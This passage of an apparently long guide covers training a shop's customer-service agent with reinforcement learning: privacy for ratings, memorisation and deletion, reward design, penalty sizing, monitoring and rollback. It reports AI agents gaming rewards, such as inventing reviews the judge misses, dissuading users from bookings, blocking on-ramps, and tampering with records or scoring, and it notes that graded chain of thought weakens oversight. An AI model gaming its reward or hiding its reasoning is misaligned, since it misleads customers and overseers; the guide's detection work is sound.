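Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, one record can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and up to about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real leakage may be much lower.

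Randomised response applies the idea to a single rating. The customer's phone sends her true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1 it sends the truth 73% of the time. Even someone who steals the shop's database can't be sure what she thought.

The shop can still estimate the average. If a share p of customers are satisfied, it expects thumbs-up from 0.27 + 0.46p of them. With 60% satisfied, it sees about 55% and can solve for p. But each percentage point of real satisfaction moves the observed share by only 0.46 points, so solving for p multiplies the random error by 1/0.46, or about 2.16. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the shop needs 2.16² ≈ 4.7 times as many ratings for the same precision when opinion is evenly split. It needs about 11 times as many when 90% are satisfied, because nearly unanimous ratings vary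 little to begin with.

This gets worse when customers give more than one rating. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse the case where one person gives m ratings. Protecting all of them together leaves each rating a privacy budget of only ε/m. With five ratings and ε = 1, the phone sends the truth 55% of the time, and the shop needs about 4.3 times as many customers as it would if each gave a single rating. Zhang and colleagues propose averaging each person's influence on the reward model before adding noise, which makes extra ratings useful again. On two text-generation tasks, their method did better than other ways of protecting whole users, but it protects only the ratings and treats the conversations as public.

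To protect the text as well, trainers add noise during training. For each record, the algorithm calculates how that record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise and updates the model. In GRPO, the answers to one prompt affect each other's advantages, so Zhao and colleagues treat all the answers to a prompt as one record and limit their combined effect.

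Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, added noise in all three stages of preference training, including the reward model. The table shows how much of the improvement over the starting model remained, using their results for GPT-2 Medium and those of Zhao and colleagues for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Study and task | ε | Gain with privacy | Gain without | Share kept |
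|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: positive film reviews | 4 | 3.21 | 3.73 | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues: summaries that people prefer | 4 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 49% |
| Zhao and colleagues: MATH | 8 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GSM8K | 8 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues: CommonsenseQA | 8 | 4.71 | 10.52 | 45% |

The first two rows are in reward points and the others in percentage points of accuracy. The task closest to the shop's, which depends on human preferences, lost about half its gain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that noise does the most harm where the model has most left to learn, though they did not test this separately. About half of their gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format.

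These models are small and GPT-2 is very old, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers a single prompt, so a customer who writes three prompts at ε = 8 has a combined guarantee of only ε = 24, which is almost meaningless.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply privacy protection only when learning the reward, then derive the policy from the protected reward model. Their method outperformed earlier private methods on a public dataset of preferences about AI assistants. The privacy guarantee holds through any later training that doesn't use the private data again, so the method suits a shop whose policy-training prompts contain no customer messages.

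### What a trained model remembers

The amount of noise the shop needs depends partly on how much its model would memorise without it. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation at Google using invented programs. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the beginning, reproduced the rest almost exactly and a model that had never seen the example did not.

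| How the model met the examples | Memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% |
| Direct preference learning, with no reward model | 18.2% to 19.5% |
| Only through a reward model trained on them | 0.9% |
| As prompts in reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |

A reward model passes on only a score for each answer, which carries little information about the examples the reward model learned from. But 43% to 47% of the examples that the model being trained had memorised in fine-tuning were still memorised after reinforcement learning, so a shop that first fine-tunes its agent on old chats shouldn't expect the later training to erase them.

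Checking a model's output for near-exact copies of its training data is a narrow test of privacy. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that string matching misses at least nine tenths of what researchers can extract. A paraphrase that leaves out a customer's address could still reveal that she had a foot operation.

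Training can also leave detectable traces of a prompt even when the model doesn't copy it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training to detect which prompts had been used. Given one used and one unused mathematics prompt, the method ranked the used one higher about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For instruction-following and tool-use prompts, the figure was about 70%. The method needs the model's weights and an earlier version of the model, so a customer who can only chat with the agent couldn't run it.

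### When a customer asks for deletion after training

The shop can delete her chat, ratings and coded links immediately, but the model's weights contain no separate entry for her to delete. If the shop updates its agent as Cursor does, every version since her chat builds on one trained on it. The shop therefore needs to log which conversations went into each training run.

The cleanest remedy is to retrain without her data, starting from a version saved before the shop used it. If the chat is old, that means repeating nearly all the training done since. A small shop could instead retrain its agent in full every month from the original model, using only the records it still has permission to use. Her data would then affect the agent for a month at most.

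Until then, the shop can block her details in the agent's output or train the agent not to mention them. This is a stopgap, because a model may still hold information that it rarely gives out. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on harmless factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce 37% of a test set of real email addresses from the energy company Enron, up from 15.5%. The models produced none of the invented addresses included as a control, so they were recalling real ones memorised earlier. The experiment didn't test deliberate suppression, but it suggests that an owner should repeat any leak test after each new round of training.

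Checking that her influence has gone is harder. The audit by Liu and colleagues requires the weights and earlier versions, which the shop has. It also needs a program that can mark answers right or wrong, which the shop has for prices and refund limits but not for advice. Differential privacy would have limited her influence in advance, but it doesn't delete anything, and a regulator would still have to decide whether that was enough.

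The shop can make deletion easier by never training the agent directly on customers' messages. It could use their ratings to train a small reward model, then have the agent practise on conversations written by staff. If a customer asked for deletion, the shop would rebuild the reward model, which takes much less computing than retraining the agent. The results of Pappu and colleagues suggest that very little of the customer's text would have reached the agent. The agent would still carry some influence from the old reward model until the agent itself was next rebuilt, and it would practise only with customers the staff had invented.

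## Combining signals and checking them

Every signal the shop can legally use has a known weakness, and the training algorithm needs one number for each reply. The owner therefore has to combine the signals, then test the result before and during training.

### Four ways to join signals

| Method | Reward for a reply | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6 × judge's score + 0.4 × predicted rating | Qualities the owner would trade against each other |
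| Gate | 0 if the price is false, otherwise the score | Requirements that a program can check almost without error |
| Penalty | Score − P for each false claim the judge finds | Misconduct that a judge detects imperfectly |
| Constraint | The score, while at most 15% of conversations go to staff | Rates over many conversations, where one case does no harm |

A weighted sum determines how much gain on one signal offsets a loss on another. With the weights in the table, a reply that loses 0.2 on the judge's score keeps the same total if it gains 0.3 on the rating. A signal's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies between drafts. If four drafts typically differ by 0.05 on the judge's score and 0.4 on the rating, the judge moves the total by 0.03 and the rating moves it by 0.16. The rating then has about five times the influence despite its smaller weight. Each signal's influence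 can also change during training. Once nearly every draft is accurate, accuracy no longer separates them, and a trivial feature that still varies may determine which draft training reinforces.

Giving a doubtful signal a small weight gives little protection. Wang and colleagues planted a bias toward a particular layout in their judge and tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. With each bonus, the layout took about 140 training steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers. One likely reason is that GRPO rescales the advantages in each group, so a small difference in reward can still produce a full-sized update.

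A gate sets a draft's score to 0 for a violation such as a false price, however courteous the draft is. But one violation can hide the differences between the other drafts. Suppose four drafts would score 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60. Training discourages the 0.50 draft because it is below the mean of 0.55. If one of the 0.55 drafts quotes a false price and drops to 0, the mean falls to 0.41, and training now reinforces the 0.50 draft. An agent that often trips a gate therefore learns little beyond how to avoid it.

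A constraint sets a limit on an average, and training adjusts the penalty needed to meet it. To limit handovers to staff, the trainer subtracts an amount λ from the reward for each one, raising λ while the handover rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below. Suppose handing over earns the agent 0.3 points more than continuing in the hardest 10% of conversations and 0.1 points more in another 15%. With λ at zero, the agent hands over 25% of conversations. Once λ passes 0.1, handing over the easier group lowers the agent's reward, so the rate drops to 10%.

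The owner still has to know that 15% is a sensible limit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. A limit on an average also can't rule out something that must never happen, because an agent can meet the limit by treating 99% of customers well and cheating the rest.

### How large a penalty has to be

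Suppose an invented claim raises a reply's score by 0.15 on average, compared with honest selling. If the judge catches every invention, a penalty P above 0.15 makes lying score worse than honesty on average. If it catches 40%, the average penalty for lying is only 0.4 × P, so P must exceed 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.

Judges also accuse honest replies. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of them, honesty costs 0.1 × P, and what deters lying is the difference between the two costs:

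P > gain from lying / (share of lies caught − share of honest replies flagged)

| Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.375 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 10% | No penalty works |

The overall catch rate doesn't show whether the judge misses some kinds of lie entirely. Suppose half the lies are invented guarantees, of which the judge catches 80%, and half are invented customer reviews, which it never catches. The average is still 40%. With a penalty of 0.75, a reply with an invented guarantee earns 0.375 less on average than an honest one, so training removes it. A reply with an invented review keeps its 0.15 advantage, and gains another 0.075 if it escapes the false flags that honest replies attract. Training then teaches the agent to invent reviews, and the overall catch rate falls towards zero.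 The simulated booking agent made a similar switch when it stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them. The owner should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of lie separately, and find another way to stop the kinds the judge misses.

Raising the penalty can make the agent worse at its task. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of the honest replies that quote product details and none of the vague ones, a penalty of 0.75 lowers the average reward for honest, detailed replies by 0.15, and the agent learns to be vague. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained with a penalty also became much less persuasive. Making the judge more accurate usually helps more than raising the penalty.

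The same judge would be unreliable if it controlled a gate. If an honest reply to one customer is worth 0.60 and a dishonest one 0.75, the gate reduces the average rewards to 0.54 and 0.45, so honesty earns more. With an awkward customer, where the replies are worth 0.20 and 0.35, the averages are 0.18 and 0.21. Lying then earns more because the gate takes away less reward when it catches a lie. A fixed penalty deters lying equally in both cases.

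A constraint on the flagged rate would fail differently. The judge would flag 10% of even a perfectly honest agent's replies, so if the owner set the limit at 1%, λ would keep rising until the agent stopped making any claim the judge might question.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The owner can also limit how far training moves the agent from a version that staff already know and trust. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how much protection this gives. They assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions of a starting policy. They measure the distance between the two policies by the chi-squared divergence, χ², which compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. If the starting policy sometimes does everything the new one does, then

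true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. With r = 0.8, the bound works out like this:

| Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 6.25 | −0.38 |

The proxy gain more than doubles from the first row to the last, but in the last row the trained agent could be worse than the one the owner started with. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy minus σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. The shop could estimate r by having staff score a few hundred of the current agent's conversations and comparing their scores with the reward. The penalty's coefficient, σ√(1 − r²), is 0.6σ at r = 0.8 and 0.87σ at r = 0.5.

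Language-model trainers usually penalise the KL divergence instead, which discourages behaviour that was once very rare less strongly. Suppose two habits each grow to 10% of replies, one from 1% and the other from 0.01%. The KL divergence is about 4 times as large for the second habit, and √χ² about 11 times as large. The second habit is more worrying because the shop has almost no experience of how accurately its reward scores such replies.

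The usual penalty also compares the two policies one action at a time, so it can miss a drift over a long conversation. If the agent's chance of ending the conversation at each turn falls from 20% to 10%, every turn looks nearly normal, but the average conversation doubles from five turns to ten. Counting how often the agent reaches each situation detects this change.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations where the proxy was known to fail. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the unpenalised agent learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

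| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended far below its starting point. The χ² penalty prevented this in all four tasks, but the amount of improvement varied. In insulin dosing, the agent achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward, compared with about 11% in the pandemic task.

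These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each task, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. The chat result fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty mostly works like stopping early, since a run that stops before the decline ends above its starting point. The two ways of measuring distance are the same for single answers, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language-model agents that use tools over many turns, as in the shop's case. They did not test such agents. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

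Penalties of this kind discourage changes to good and bad habits alike. If the current agent already oversells, staying close to it preserves the overselling.

### Testing the reward before training

Scoring old conversations for an hour can expose flaws in the reward that would otherwise take a training run to find. Staff can take fifty good replies and make copies that each contain one fault listed in the specification, such as a false price, an invented review, a needless refund or a pushy deadline. The reward should score each original above its copies. Counting how often it fails to do so for each fault also gives the catch rates used in the penalty formula.

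The owner should also score lazy strategies: refunding everyone, handing every case to staff, answering each message with another question, and making a broken tool call. If any of them scores higher on average than the staff's own replies, the agent will probably learn it. Cursor's agent learned two such strategies, and this test might have revealed both.

Staff can look for faults in the reward that nobody anticipated by checking the replies it scores highest. The current agent writes 64 replies to each message, and staff compare the highest-scoring one with a random one of the 64 without knowing which is which. Repeating this with 4 and 16 replies shows how the results change as selection for high reward gets stronger. If staff prefer the highest-scoring of 4 replies to a random one but prefer a random one to the highest-scoring of 64, the reward is already failing.

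Choosing the best of n answers shifts the distribution of the agent's answers by a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.7, so this test would need a very large n to match a long training run, which may shift the answers much further. The test finds flaws that appear while the answers are still close to the starting agent's. If 3% of the winning answers have a particular fault, staff who read 100 of them have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

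The owner should also compare the training judge with a stronger reference judge and look at the direction of its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues checked several candidates against their panel's majority verdict before their main runs.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
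| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Awarding undeserved points is more dangerous than withholding deserved ones, because training steers the agent towards whatever earns credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never withholds a deserved point, but it awards so many undeserved ones that an agent trained on its scores would have plenty to exploit. GPT-OSS-20B did nearly as well as the larger GPT-OSS model, which matters to teams that pay for their own computing.

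This test can rule out a bad judge but, as the Scale AI runs showed, can't prove that a judge is good. The reference judge can also be wrong. The three panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 on the same measure. Experts agree with one another about as well, but staff should still mark some of the replies themselves.

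### What the judge reads

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge could score that reasoning too. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading it during reinforcement learning. People and monitoring systems use the reasoning to spot misbehaviour, and it becomes less reliable evidence once training has shaped it.

The policy of not grading a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, is easy to break by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, this happened in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated and kept its policy, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

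The shop's judge should read the customer's message, the reply, the agent's tool calls and the records it opened. A program should remove the agent's reasoning before the conversation reaches the judge, and a second check on every batch should confirm the removal worked. Staff can still read the reasoning when they investigate a problem, but they should base any new penalty on what the agent told the customer or did in the shop's systems.

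### Watching a run

Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model every 25 training steps on the same 300 prompts. The shop can do the same, score the replies with both the training judge and the reference judge, and plot the two averages. If the training score diverges from the reference score, as it did with the weak judge, the exploitation rate can show which criteria are involved, and the self-internalization gap is a cheaper second check.

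Wang and colleagues counted gaming as having started in their experiments once both the gap between the training reward and the clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers using the planted trick had passed set thresholds. Neither sign is conclusive alone, since a gap can have an innocent cause and a habit can spread because it helps. For most biases, the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried gave nearly the same starting step. For the layout bias, the start ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the owner shouldn't expect every problem to begin at a clear moment.

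The shop doesn't know in advance which trick to look for, so a program can track simple features at every test, such as reply length, apologies, refunds, questions, handovers and failed tool calls. At the speed most tricks spread in CHERRL, a habit would grow by about 10 percentage points between tests. With 300 replies, chance rarely moves a feature by that much, so a 10-point jump is a good reason to read conversations.

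Staff should start with the highest-scoring replies, because successful reward gaming will show up there. They can compare replies from early and late in training, note what changed, and count how often the change appears. To find when it began, they can check the version saved midway between the two and keep halving the interval, which takes four comparisons for 16 saved versions. Wang and colleagues' detection agent works in much the same way.

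General-purpose tools also detected gaming in the same tests but dated its start less reliably. With an Opus model, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put the start of the layout gaming at step 121, which was 180 steps too early.

Staff should also read some conversations chosen at random, because reading only suspicious ones would miss problems that no counter covers. Anthropic has made a similar commitment to review a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the published principles for its model Claude.

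### When to stop, and what to do next

Test scores are noisy, so a single dip in the reference score is a poor reason to stop training. If the standard deviation of scores across replies is 0.25, an average over 300 replies has a standard error of about 0.014, and two versions could differ by 0.04 by chance alone. A reasonable rule is to stop when the reference score has been more than 0.04 below its best in two consecutive tests, or when it has not set a new best for 100 steps. If the agent does something on the "must never" list, the owner should stop training immediately.

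The owner then keeps the version with the best reference score, even if it isn't the latest. Picking the best of twenty versions favors those that scored well by luck, so the chosen version needs to be tested again on new messages before anyone relies on its score.

If a faulty agent is already serving customers, the first step is to roll back to the previous version, before diagnosing the fault. Staff should also contact any customers the agent misled. If the agent had merely learned all it could from the judge, stopping training early is enough. But if the reward signal reinforced bad behaviour, the owner has to repair the signal before any more training, add the new examples to the set of known bad replies, and repeat the tests above.

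After a reward is repaired, going back to a version of the agent saved before the bad habit began is usually quicker than continuing from the latest one. Continuing works only while the agent still sometimes behaves well, because GRPO learns from differences within a group of replies. If the habit appears in 50% of replies, 99% of groups of eight contain replies both with and without it. That share falls to 34% when the habit appears in 95% of replies, and to 8% when it appears in 99%. In the remaining groups, the repaired reward deducts the same amount from every reply, so the agent learns nothing about the habit.

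If the agent has altered records or interfered with its scoring, the owner should retrain from the original model, because scores since then can't be trusted and the behaviour may have started before anyone noticed. Older versions may also have learned from data that customers have since withdrawn, so the shop needs the training log to determine which versions it may still use.

The large developers now apply a version of this discipline to whole projects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public, and gives GPT‑6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. Both are the company's own accounts of its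 rules. It would help the shop to write down the conditions for stopping before the run starts, when nobody yet has a promising agent to defend.

### The shop agent's reward

The reward for each reply is

R = −1 if a program check fails, and otherwise
R = Q − 0.75 × F − λ × H, but never below −1

Program checks cover prices, stock, deadlines, guarantees, refund limits, broken tool calls and attempted blocked actions. The gate gives a reward of −1 rather than 0 because penalties can take an ordinary reply below zero, and an agent could then improve its score by triggering a gate set at 0.

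F is the number of false claims that the judge finds. The penalty of 0.75 is higher than the required 0.50, so lying doesn't raise the agent's expected reward unless the judge catches fewer than 30% of false claims. H is 1 if the agent hands the conversation to staff, and the trainer adjusts λ to keep handovers at or below 15%. Messages about injuries or safety equipment go to staff automatically and don't count toward this limit.

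Q is the judge's score, from 0 to 1.

| The reply | Weight |
|---|---|
| Deals with everything she asked | 0.25 |
| Recommends a product that suits the use she described | 0.25 |
| Makes a reasonable refund decision | 0.15 |
| Gives a useful reason for its recommendation | 0.15 |
| Applies no pressure, and mentions a cheaper product if it would do | 0.10 |
| Includes nothing irrelevant | 0.10 |

The judge decides which criteria apply from the customer's message alone, before the agent replies, so the agent can't choose an easier test. A program then rescales the weights of those criteria to total 1. A handover earns a Q of up to 0.6, depending on how complete and accurate the note is.

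For the customer with the leaking boots, and a judge that catches 40% of lies and flags 10% of honest replies, the average rewards are:

| Reply | Q | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refund and the right boots, with a reason from real reviews | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Refund and the right boots, with no reason | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Refund and the right boots, with invented reviews | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Refund and nothing else | 0.35 | 0.28 |
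| Refund and the right boots, with an invented guarantee | Not scored | −1 |

Training scores each reply as if it were the whole episode and subtracts a χ² penalty for moving away from the agent that staff already trust. The training judge has an open licence, and the reference judge never affects training.

Ratings and revenue get zero weight in the combined reward because customers miss some errors and sales are too noisy for a shop of this size. Both still help with the checks.

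| When | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Good replies outscore their faulty copies, and staff prefer the best of 64 to a random reply | Repair the reward |
| Every 25 steps | The reference score keeps pace, no counted feature jumps by 10 points, and staff find nothing wrong in the top 20 replies and 20 random ones | Stop and roll back |
| Before release | Staff prefer the new agent in 100 blind comparisons with the current one | Keep the current agent |
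| After release | A random half of customers, who get the new agent, make no more repeat complaints than the other half | Withdraw it |

A small shop can run the last check. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a rise in repeat complaints from 20% to 24% takes about 1,600 conversations with each agent, or 16 days. Returns and late refunds are too rare for such a comparison, so staff review them one at a time, using the coded record of what the agent recommended. They add any wrong advice they find to the next version's tests as a known bad reply.
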